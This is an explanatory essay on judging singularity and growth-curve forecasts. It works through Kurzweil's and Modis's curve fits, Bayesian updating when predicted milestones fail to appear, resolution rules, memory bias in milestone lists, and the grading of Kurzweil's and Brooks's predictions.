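# How to judge a growth-based forecast when its predicted breakthroughs have not occurred

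## Growth curves and the dates they predict

A growth-based forecast is a prediction made by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it. Sales planners and demographers routinely do this over short spans. Bolder forecasters extend the record of technology, or of the whole history of life, and conclude that breakthroughs on the scale of the printing press or the Internet will arrive at ever shorter intervals until change is too fast for humans to understand, a point they call the singularity. Some of their predicted dates have passed, and others fall before 2050.

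To predict when an event will happen, a forecaster picks a driver, meaning a measurable quantity whose growth should bring about the event, and fits a curve to its past values. The forecaster then decides what level of the driver the event requires and extends the curve to find the year it reaches that level. For example, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. He set the required level at the computing speed of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations a second per connection). His curve reached that level around 2023, and the combined capacity of all human brains around 2049.

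The method is appealing partly because it doesn't need an exact figure for the required level. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by less than seven years. The choice of curve matters far more, as does the assumption that the event follows once the driver reaches the required level. Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient.

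### Three curves

An exponential curve grows by a constant percentage in each period:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value, k the growth rate, t the time elapsed and e a constant of about 2.718. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by about 7.2 per cent a year (k = 0.0693) doubles every ten years, reaching 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 102,400 after a century.

Rabbits in a fenced field multiply like this only until the grass runs short. The logistic curve, or S-curve, builds in the limit:

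x(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the logistic curve's ceiling, t₀ its midpoint and a its steepness. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis sets M at 100, t₀ at 50 and a at 0.1, and plots the curve beside the exponential that it resembles early on. At time 0 both curves are at 0.67. By time 30 the logistic has reached 11.9 and the exponential 13.5. At time 70 the logistic is at 88, close to its ceiling, while the exponential has passed 700.

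Modis holds that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, and in 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so computing as a whole stays exponential through this century. Modis replies that the overall curve formed by successive S-curves is itself an S-curve and also levels off. The formulas cannot show who is right, and early data hardly can either, because an exponential and an S-curve are nearly identical at first.

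In a hyperbolic curve the growth rate itself rises. The simplest version is

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

where t* is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. Take C = 2,000 and t* = 20 years. The quantity starts at 100 and reaches 200 after ten years, just as the exponential did, but it then reaches 400 after 15 years, 800 after 17.5 and 20,000 after 19.9. At year 20 the formula divides by zero. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* gives a handy way to recognise such growth: plot 1/x instead of x, and the points fall along a straight line that meets zero at t*. Fits of this kind to world population are an old exercise. One from 1960 put t* at 13 November 2026, and Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

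Of the three curves, only the hyperbolic one reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential takes ten years for every doubling, so it is finite at every date, and the logistic never passes M. In the hyperbolic example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

The philosopher Toby Ord states the condition in general form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation

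dx/dt = k · xᵖ

in which the speed of growth depends on the size already reached. With p = 1 the solution is an exponential. With any p above 1 it is a hyperbola of some kind, and x becomes infinite at a finite date. Growing faster than an exponential is not enough by itself, though. If the speed of growth is x · log x, the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, and Ord shows that it takes for ever to reach infinity. Kurzweil's computing curve is a double exponential. He acknowledges the consequence: mathematically his growth rates stay finite, and there is no rupture.

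When p exceeds 1, the time left until the singularity is 1/(εg), where g is the present growth rate and ε is p − 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to software that speeds up its own improvement. With ε = 0.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, growth becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, not a forecast. That caution makes sense because halving ε doubles the wait to 33 months, and setting it to zero removes the singularity altogether. An exponential forecast tolerates a large error in the required level, but a modest error in the exponent can shift a hyperbolic forecast by years.

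### Milestones that crowd together

Some forecasters list milestones, the events they count as breaks in history, and study the gaps between them instead of measuring a driver. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) uses 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential curve, and preferred the logistic. In the exponential version, each gap is 0.47 times as long as the one before, and the next milestone comes 13.4 years after the Internet.

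Call the total of all future waits S:

S = 13.4 + 13.4 × 0.47 + 13.4 × 0.47² + …

Multiplying S by 0.47 gives the same series without its first term. So S − 0.47S = 13.4, and S = 13.4 / 0.53, or about 25.3 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore have to occur within about 25 years of 1995, the year Modis assigned to the Internet milestone, which puts the end of the series around 2020. His own later estimate put the moment of infinite change within a year of 2022.

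Modis's curve can reach infinity at a finite date, which an exponential in time never does, because it is exponential only when plotted against the milestone's number. Plotted against the calendar, it is a hyperbola. At every milestone, the time left before the pile-up equals the next wait divided by 0.53, so the frequency of milestones varies as 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the pile-up.

Shrinking intervals do not necessarily converge on a finite date. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil measured progress in years at the pace of the year 2000 and expected the next 20 such years of progress to take 14 calendar years and the 20 after that to take seven. His rule is that the pace doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. Under this rule, the intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. If they kept halving instead, they would converge on 2028.

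| Step | Each wait 0.47 of the last: wait (total), years | Pace doubles every decade: wait (total), years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 (13.4) | 12.5 (12.5) |
| 2 | 6.3 (19.7) | 6.6 (19.2) |
| 3 | 3.0 (22.7) | 4.5 (23.7) |
| 5 | 0.7 (24.7) | 2.8 (29.9) |
| 10 | 0.015 (25.3) | 1.4 (38.9) |

A historian could hardly tell the two columns apart after two steps, although only one leads to a mathematical singularity.

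Real waits would also vary around their averages. Li and colleagues study the case in which each wait is random and the average shrinks by a constant factor each time. The total wait is still finite, but it is random too, so the model gives a range of possible dates. If Modis's waits followed this pattern, the pile-up would come after 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 years. A forecast that gives only a single year omits this spread.

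### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known dates concern machine intelligence, and the argument behind them comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

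The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, when merging with machines would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

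None of these three men predicted that a quantity would become infinite. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks the point at which a function breaks down, but Vinge and Kurzweil use it for a historical upheaval. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity; the usual view is that the formula will stop matching reality some time before t*. This makes the forecasts more reasonable but also harder to check. A quantity that stays finite past the predicted date does not refute them, so the test must use some other, observable event.

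### "Not yet"

The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good had predicted. Vinge's predicted period runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. Modis's exponential fit predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021, but Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none occurred. When a predicted date passes without the event, a defender of the curve can still say that the trend is sound and the event is only late.

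Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims like his for thirty years. He named calendar years so that readers could not count his own "thirty years" from whenever they read it. An event that has not happened by its predicted date may only be late, and we can't distinguish it from one that will never happen until it arrives. We therefore have to decide how much less confidence to place in a forecast for each year that passes without the event.

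Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1, since the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

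Suppose a woman has ordered a book, and past dealings with the shop make her 80 per cent sure that the shop has posted it. Of the parcels the shop posts, 80 per cent arrive within three days, but after three days the book has not come. The probability of this is 0.2 if the shop posted the book and 1 if it did not. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.2, and her odds that the book was posted fall from 4:1 to 4:5, a probability of 44 per cent. If 95 per cent of parcels arrive within a week and the book still has not come by then, the factor for the whole week is 0.05, which reduces her original odds to 1:5, or about 17 per cent. The book could still be on its way, but she should be much less confident of that than she was at the start.

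Starting odds of zero stay at zero whatever factor they are multiplied by. A forecaster who allows no chance that the curve is wrong will therefore never come to doubt it, however many years pass without the predicted breakthroughs. Gizmodo recounts that Good, himself a Bayesian, did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind.

The size of the factor depends on how definite the claim was. If the shop had promised delivery only "some time this year", three days without a delivery would be almost equally likely whether or not the book had been sent. The factor would be close to 1, and the woman would have learned almost nothing.

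## A worked case: the milestones predicted for 2009 to 2021

In 2002, Modis published unusually definite forecasts of historical upheaval in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. He gave the wait in years for each of the next ten milestones under both an exponential and a logistic curve. He has revisited these forecasts repeatedly, most recently in 2026, so we can follow them from the raw data to the verdicts.

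### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had drawn up for their own purposes. He found eleven, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar (which scales the history of the universe to a single year), timelines from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a *Scientific American* article on the early universe. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a twelfth list without dates, and Modis supplied the dates. He compiled the thirteenth himself, partly because the others had almost nothing on the twentieth century.

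The thirteen lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that grow wider towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, each an average date for a bundle of events. Number 27, for example, combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor and Sputnik, and falls 50 years before 2000. Number 28 combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and falls five years before 2000. The averaging distorts some dates. It puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago, although Modis's own list has it at 65 million.

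In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) conceded that two of the thirteen lists in his data were not independent of the rest, and that only Sagan's covered the whole span with dates. Another came from a biology professor's class assignment that had since vanished from the Internet. Kurzweil had used the same lists in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Modis, he also counted the average of thirteen of them as another independent source.

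### Complexity as a gap turned upside down

To fit a curve, Modis needed a number for each milestone. He started from a definition:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

An event matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer before the next upheaval. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. His reasoning was that a list of only the very greatest events will have a high average importance and a fairly small spread around it. With importance fixed at I, the complexity that a milestone adds is

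ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. In his units I is about 1, so the complexity of a milestone is simply one divided by the gap in years. The industrial revolution came 123 years before the cluster he calls modern physics (radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane), so it scores 0.008. Modern physics scores 0.020 for a gap of 50 years, and the nuclear and DNA cluster 0.022 for a gap of 45.

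Modis also used equal importance to merge the lists. If one author names twice as many events as another for the same period, the extra events must be less important. He therefore scaled the lists so that each gave the same total complexity for the same period.

Modis had no separate measurement of how complicated the world had become. His data are the gaps between chosen dates, so his forecast of complexity is a forecast of the next gap. Complexity in this sense differs from a driver like computing power per dollar, which anyone can measure whether or not a breakthrough follows.

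### The two fits

Twenty-eight milestones give 27 gaps, ranging from 6 billion years down to 45. No simple curve could follow them on an ordinary calendar, so Modis plotted complexity against the milestone's number, n. The exponential that fitted best was

ln ΔC = 0.7554n − 23.749

The alternative was a logistic. Because the data record what each milestone adds and not the running total, he fitted the logistic's rate of growth, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the logistic's midpoint:

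ΔC = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(n − n₀)))(1 + e^(a(n − n₀)))]

with M = 0.1375, a = 0.7735 and n₀ = 27.89. The peak therefore falls just before milestone 28, around 1990 by his reckoning. To get a forecast, set n to 28. The exponential gives a complexity of 0.0744 for the Internet, which is where the wait of 13.4 years comes from. The logistic gives 0.0265, or 38 years.

Modis compared the fits by chi-square, which adds up the squared misses after dividing each miss by its error bar. If the curve is right and the error bars are accurate, the total should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. The total was 28.3 for the exponential, with 25 degrees of freedom, and 20.2 for the logistic, with 24. A correct curve would produce a total at least as high as the exponential's about 30 per cent of the time, and at least as high as the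 logistic's about 70 per cent of the time, so neither result is grounds for rejecting a curve.

The logistic's chi-square is 8.1 lower than the exponential's, with one extra constant, and a useless constant lowers chi-square by only about 1 on average. That would be good evidence for the logistic if the error bars were sound. But Modis took each error bar from the spread of dates within a cluster, and the milestones of the last hundred years had only one date each. He assigned these the average error, a choice he called arbitrary. The two curves also diverge at the recent milestones. The fitted exponential puts the Internet 29 years after the nuclear and DNA cluster, and the fitted logistic puts it 42 years after; the actual gap was 45. Doubling all the error bars would shrink the logistic's lead from 8.1 to 2.

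By 2006 Modis himself thought there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". In the original article, he had also appealed to common sense, arguing that on the exponential, people born in the mid-1940s would live to see all the change that can ever happen. He had also checked outside data, a list of 13 evolutionary transitions by Richard Coren that a reviewer had pointed him to. The logistic fitted to that list peaked around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, but added that it must be fortuitous. A gap of 130 years is negligible on a scale of billions of years, but a check that imprecise cannot help decide whether a milestone is due in 2009 or 2033.

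### Counting from 1995 or from 2000

The forecast dates differ between publications, although the waits hardly change. In 2002 Modis gave the waits as "years from now" and counted them from 2000. He therefore expected milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152 on the logistic curve, and all future milestones before 2026 on the exponential. But a milestone's complexity depends on the gap that follows it, so the wait for the next milestone, 13.4 years on the exponential or 38 on the logistic, should be counted from the Internet milestone in 1995.

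The dates below counted from 1995 come from Modis's 2022 table (the same figures had appeared in 2012). The dates counted from 2000 come from adding up the waits in the 2002 article.

| Milestone | Exponential, from 1995 | Exponential, from 2000 | Logistic, from 1995 | Logistic, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2013 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 | 2083 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2023 | 2146 | 2152 |
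| 32 | 2020 | 2024 | 2270 | 2276 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2025 | 2515 | 2521 |

The columns do not differ by exactly five years, partly because of rounding and partly because the later tables use slightly different values for the exponential. The original wait of 13.4 years gives 2008, which Modis also used in 2020.

Modis was already counting from 1995 in 2006, before the first date fell due, and the correction made the deadlines earlier. It therefore doesn't warrant the suspicion due to a forecaster who moves a date after it has passed. The correction still affects how to read his early verdicts. In 2012, the exponential's first milestone was three years late by the corrected count and a year away by the uncorrected one. By the end of 2026, every exponential date had passed by both counts.

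### From "overdue" to artificial intelligence

In 2006 Modis did not yet treat the two waits as competing predictions. He expected the next milestone 13.4 to 38 years after 1995, between 2008 and 2033, and considered the two ends of that range in good agreement given how crude the methods were. The shorter wait did not require endless exponential growth. He had also sketched an S-curve with its midpoint at milestone 32, which follows the exponential schedule until about 2020 and slows only afterwards, so the years without a milestone count against that S-curve too.

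Six years later, in 2012, Modis was firmer. He wrote that the events the exponential predicted were "already overdue" and that there was no obvious candidate for even one. He argued that people would notice a milestone of this size, since they had grasped the significance of the Internet as it spread and of nuclear energy well before anyone produced it. But only the 2009 milestone was due by then. In the same chapter he allowed that the exponential's end date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, so a three-year delay was weak evidence against the forecast.

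In 2020 Modis listed three missing milestones, which had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In 2022 he raised the count to five and reported "many small ones but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He took this as support for the logistic, whose next milestone was not due until 2033. For that date he suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and for 2078 teleportation or the creation of life. He also recalled that Boyer's list had ended with two future milestones, the devastation of species and the environment by human activities and the disappearance of humans. The logistic forecast had a definite date, but almost any great event could have fulfilled it.

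A year later, Modis (2023) changed the verdict in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, counting AI as a milestone that had already arrived. Modis (2025) gave a fuller account in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, which dated the milestone to 2023, ten years before the logistic date, and ranked it with the Internet and the printing press. His rule was to date a milestone from when society began to feel its impact, not from its first discovery.

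Modis rebuilt the data at the same time. The new series starts with the domestication of fire, because earlier complexity values are too small to affect the curve. He kept three of the old lists (Sagan's, Boyer's and his own) and emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions. ChatGPT supplied another 25 milestones, which he checked and edited. The result was 128 events in 14 clusters, with AI as number 14. A new logistic fit put the next milestone in 2052, or in 2050 using only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in the data. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis kept to a date around 2050 and suggested a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing as the milestone.

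If AI counts as a milestone, it came 28 years after the Internet. The exponential predicted a gap of 13.4 years and the logistic 38, so the logistic was closer, though still off by a decade. The exponential does badly whether or not AI counts, because it predicted five milestones by 2021 and the revised list has only one after 1995, which came two years past that deadline. Whether AI belongs on the list depends on what qualifies as a milestone, which Modis had not defined beforehand.

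### A milestone without a value

A milestone's complexity is the inverse of the time until the next milestone, so the latest milestone never has a value. The Internet would have scored 0.071 if the next milestone had arrived in 2009, as the exponential predicted. It scores 0.036 with AI as the next milestone in 2023, and would have scored 0.026 if the next milestone had not come until 2033, even though the Internet itself is the same in all three cases. Modis acknowledges that AI raised the Internet's complexity by arriving ten years earlier than he had expected.

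Each year without a new milestone therefore lowers the highest complexity value that the Internet can still receive. Once a new milestone closes the gap, the delay is recorded as lower complexity, which looks like slower growth. Adding a recent event to the list has the opposite effect and raises the curve immediately. In the 2022 paper, Modis left the Internet's value blank, as his definition required. But by 2022 the gap was already known to exceed 26 years, and his fit did not use that fact. He considered the missing milestones separately, as a comment on the curves.

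AI now occupies the blank position, and its rating has already changed. In 2023 Modis expected it to contribute somewhat less complexity than the Internet, and two years later he expected slightly more. By his definition, AI outranks the Internet only if the next milestone arrives in less than 28 years, before 2051. His two forecasts for that milestone are 2050 and 2052, one on each side of the cutoff. Because the ranking depends entirely on when a later event occurs, evidence about AI's effects in the meantime can't settle it.

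### Gaps of 46, 46 and 28 years

Modis maintains that complexity is at or near its peak, and he thinks the gaps between milestones have recently been shrinking more slowly. His table places modern physics 97 years before 2000, the nuclear and DNA cluster 51 years before, the Internet five years before and AI 23 years after, so the last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years.

The claim about compression has some support, but steady exponential shrinkage describes the recent past poorly. The two gaps before these were 287 and 103 years, so each new gap used to be less than half as long as the previous one. The next gap was no shorter, and the one after that was about 40 per cent shorter. A straight line through the logarithms of all thirteen gaps, the simplest exponential fit, would have put AI only 13 years after the Internet. It would also put the next milestone five or six years after AI, in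 2028 or 2029.

But the gaps are still shrinking, even if more slowly, and the most recent is the shortest on the list. If milestones were becoming rarer, the gaps would lengthen. The pause at 46 years also depends on the choice of dates. When Modis averages all 128 events instead of using the major ones, the same three gaps become 55, 44 and 28 years, each shorter than the last.

A 28-year gap is also too short for the logistic of 2002. That curve has a complexity of about 0.027 at its peak, so the shortest gap it allows is nearly 38 years. To accommodate AI, Modis needed a taller bell, and the new one allows gaps as short as 26 or 27 years. The peak also moved, from 27.89 on a list of 28 milestones in 2002 to about 13.7 on a list of 14 in 2025. Its date shifted from around 1990 to around 2015, and both times it fell just before the latest milestone. Modis regards the two results as largely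 compatible, with the Internet now slightly before the top instead of at it. A less favourable reading is that a bell curve fitted to a series that is still rising, but less steeply than before, will tend to peak near the end of the data whenever someone fits it.

The quality of the new fit can't settle the matter, because very few points shape it. Modis says that the forecasts depend heavily on the six milestones from the Renaissance onward, which supply only five gaps for a curve with three adjustable constants. He reports an R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But every gap before the Renaissance has a complexity close to zero on his scale, so the same five points largely determine R² too. In 2006 Modis criticised Kurzweil for treating R² as a stamp of quality and recommended chi-square instead.

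On Modis's list of major events, no gap between events since the domestication of fire has been longer than the one before it. From those events, he forecasts that the next gap will be 27 years, which is shorter than the last, and that the first gap longer than the one before it will end in 2085.

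## Deciding beforehand what counts as the event

Modis had forecast events on the scale of the Internet without saying how anyone would recognise one. When he reported in 2022 that five of these milestones were missing, a defender of the exponential forecast could have proposed the smartphone, gene editing or Facebook as one of them. To conclude that such an event has not occurred, people need a resolution rule, which is a statement written before the forecast date that specifies what counts as the event and who will check.

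Some forecasts include a rule for judging them. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that electric models would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, which leaves no room for dispute. A forecast of "a breakthrough as important as the Internet" has no such threshold, and making it checkable takes several decisions.

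### What a rule has to settle

The rule can set a threshold or leave the decision to judges. Thresholds are easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. If the test were how many people use a technology, Facebook would pass easily, whether or not it is as important as the printing press. Judges can follow the spirit of the forecast, but they have their own biases. Brooks relied on general opinion for one of his 2018 predictions, that a "generally agreed upon" next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later judged the prediction correct because large language models gained that recognition in 2023.

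The date of a breakthrough also depends on which stage of development counts as the event. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, with deployment later still. The tables in Brooks (2019) give three dates for a robot that can find its way around an ordinary American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Two people who agree on every fact about such a robot could disagree by nine years about when it arrived because they count different stages as its arrival.

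Clusters of events are harder to date than single events. Modis averages the dates in a cluster, so his 2025 data put the First World War, one of 19 events in the modern physics cluster, in 1896. A rule for a cluster should specify how many of its events must have happened and whether the first, the last or the average sets the date.

Finally, the judges and the date of their vote have to be fixed in advance. Modis judged his own forecasts. Judges who can choose when to vote may wait for a convenient moment, and a fixed date prevents this. If the date is late enough, they are also less likely to mistake a fashion for a turning point.

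### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Hindsight also affects the list of past events used to make the forecast. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that both personal memory and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. A historian might then remember one great event from between one and two lifetimes ago, one from between two and four, one from between four and eight, and so on. If the remembered events lie 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 lifetimes back, the gaps between them are 8, 4, 2 and 1 lifetimes. The gaps would halve like this even if great events had occurred at a steady rate.

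Remembering one event per doubling of age produces a hyperbola. An event A years ago is followed by another A/2 years later, so milestones appear to arrive at a rate of 2/A per year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to Modis's milestones and found almost exactly this pattern, a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) with an R² of 0.999. The match between 2.054 and 2 may be luck, since the constant depends on how many events a compiler keeps. But either accelerating history or fading memory could produce a nearly perfect hyperbola, so we can't tell which did from the fit alone.

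The two explanations imply different end dates. If memory creates the pattern, the curve always runs to infinity near the lifetime of whoever compiled the events, and someone compiling them the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity around 1500. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* reaches a similar conclusion, that the singularity "will always appear as if it is about to happen".

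Korotayev reports that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list from different sources, without knowing of Modis's, and that it yields a singularity in 2027. The agreement makes it less likely that Modis's personal taste produced the curve. It is weaker evidence against a memory effect, because both men used sources written at roughly the same time.

The usual graph adds to the impression. Kurzweil plotted the age of each event against the time to the next event, with both axes rising by factors of ten. Every event on such a list is in the past, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age. If the list has one event from each power of ten, say 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 years ago, the gaps are 450, 4,500 and 45,000 years, and they fall on a straight line towards the present. Any list with events from every scale of time will look roughly like this. Modis's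 time buckets nearly guarantee the pattern, because they widen towards the past and each supplies one date.

Modis himself raised the memory problem in his 2012 chapter, where he asked whether there might be "no acceleration at all". He later recalled that he included the passage despite the editor's vehement objections. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was. Fading memory alone, he wrote, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

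Modis returned to the passage in 2025 and replied that the few greatest events in 700,000 years were unlikely to be forgotten. He also thinks that the period since the Renaissance, which largely determines his forecasts, is too short for any event of that importance to have been forgotten.

The point about the Renaissance is stronger, and it probably does rule out forgetting as a source of error in the recent gaps. It doesn't rule out the opposite error, promoting recent events that later generations will rank lower. His own list may contain an example. The 2025 table describes milestone 14 as "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so Facebook's category is now part of a milestone. The four scientists who suggested additions could hardly correct for this, since they had seen his list first.

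For the years from 2009 to 2021, however, this bias favored the exponential forecast. Judges who overrate recent events should be more likely to count a false milestone than to miss a real one. If they still find none, that is stronger evidence against the forecast, unless the missing event is a kind that takes decades to be recognized as important.

### Kurzweil's predictions and their graders

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. Several people have graded them, with very different results.

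In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, found this hard to believe and organised an outside assessment, which he summarised in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them produced a total of 531 ratings. Each grader followed a separate random order, so that nobody could pick the easy or notorious statements.

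*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* gives Armstrong's instructions for deciding whether a prediction came true. Anything true by 2011 counted, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. A statement counted as a successful prediction only if a person who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Armstrong told graders not to give ambiguous predictions the benefit of the doubt, and not to penalize predictions that now seem obvious. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, worked from nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to grade.

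| Grader | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

Disputes about the meaning of words explain more of the gap for 2009 than disputes about timing, which explain little of it. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, most of which Kurzweil expected to come true within a year or two, his score would still be 78 per cent. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. Armstrong told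 his graders to ask what a reader in 1999 would have imagined, and few readers then would have pictured a camera when they read "portable computers".

The way a grader divides the text also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which is a score of 50 per cent if the halves count as separate predictions but a failure if they count as one. In *futurist predictions*, Luu gave Kurzweil only 7 per cent, but used a list from Wikipedia, so both the selection of predictions and the grader were different.

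In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements, 34 graders and 3,078 ratings. Most graders rated every statement, so he could measure their disagreement. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the standard deviation of the ratings is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average standard deviation was 0.97. Graders were unanimous on five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images. They disagreed most (a standard deviation of 1.7) about the claim that computers would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of one would rarely be an issue. Armstrong suspected that graders interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently.

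How far a verdict should shift the odds depends on the judge's known leanings. Suppose a lenient judge would announce a milestone 90 per cent of the time if one had occurred and 40 per cent of the time if none had. If this judge finds nothing, the Bayes factor for a milestone is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A strict judge might announce a real milestone only 40 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. If the strict judge finds nothing, the factor is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers the odds much less. A finding of no breakthrough is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from someone who was eager to find one. Modis preferred the logistic, so a finding of nothing from him in 2022 is weaker evidence than the same finding from a lenient judge.

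Kurzweil does have one prediction with a proper rule. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. They negotiated detailed rules for the test, with $20,000 at stake for charity. In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but he would still call his own vision "essentially correct".

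### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks grades himself too, but he does it every January against dated, public predictions, and has promised to continue until 2050. His 2018 predictions take three forms: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. Some events have both an earliest and a latest date. He colours a date green if he was right, red if the event came sooner than he had said, and blue if he was too optimistic.

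Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he has kept the original wording of his predictions and puts later comments in a separate column. The copying isn't perfect, though. The earliest date for a first, restricted driverless taxi service is 2022 in the 2019 table but 2021 in the mid-2026 one. This is probably a slip, but it shows why the original forecast needs to be archived.

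The "no earlier than" form favors cautious forecasters, because a prediction is correct if the event never happens. Brooks noticed this at the start and reserved a paler blue for events that still had not happened years after the earliest date he gave. In January 2026 he judged that overall he had done pretty well but had been a little too optimistic, even though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

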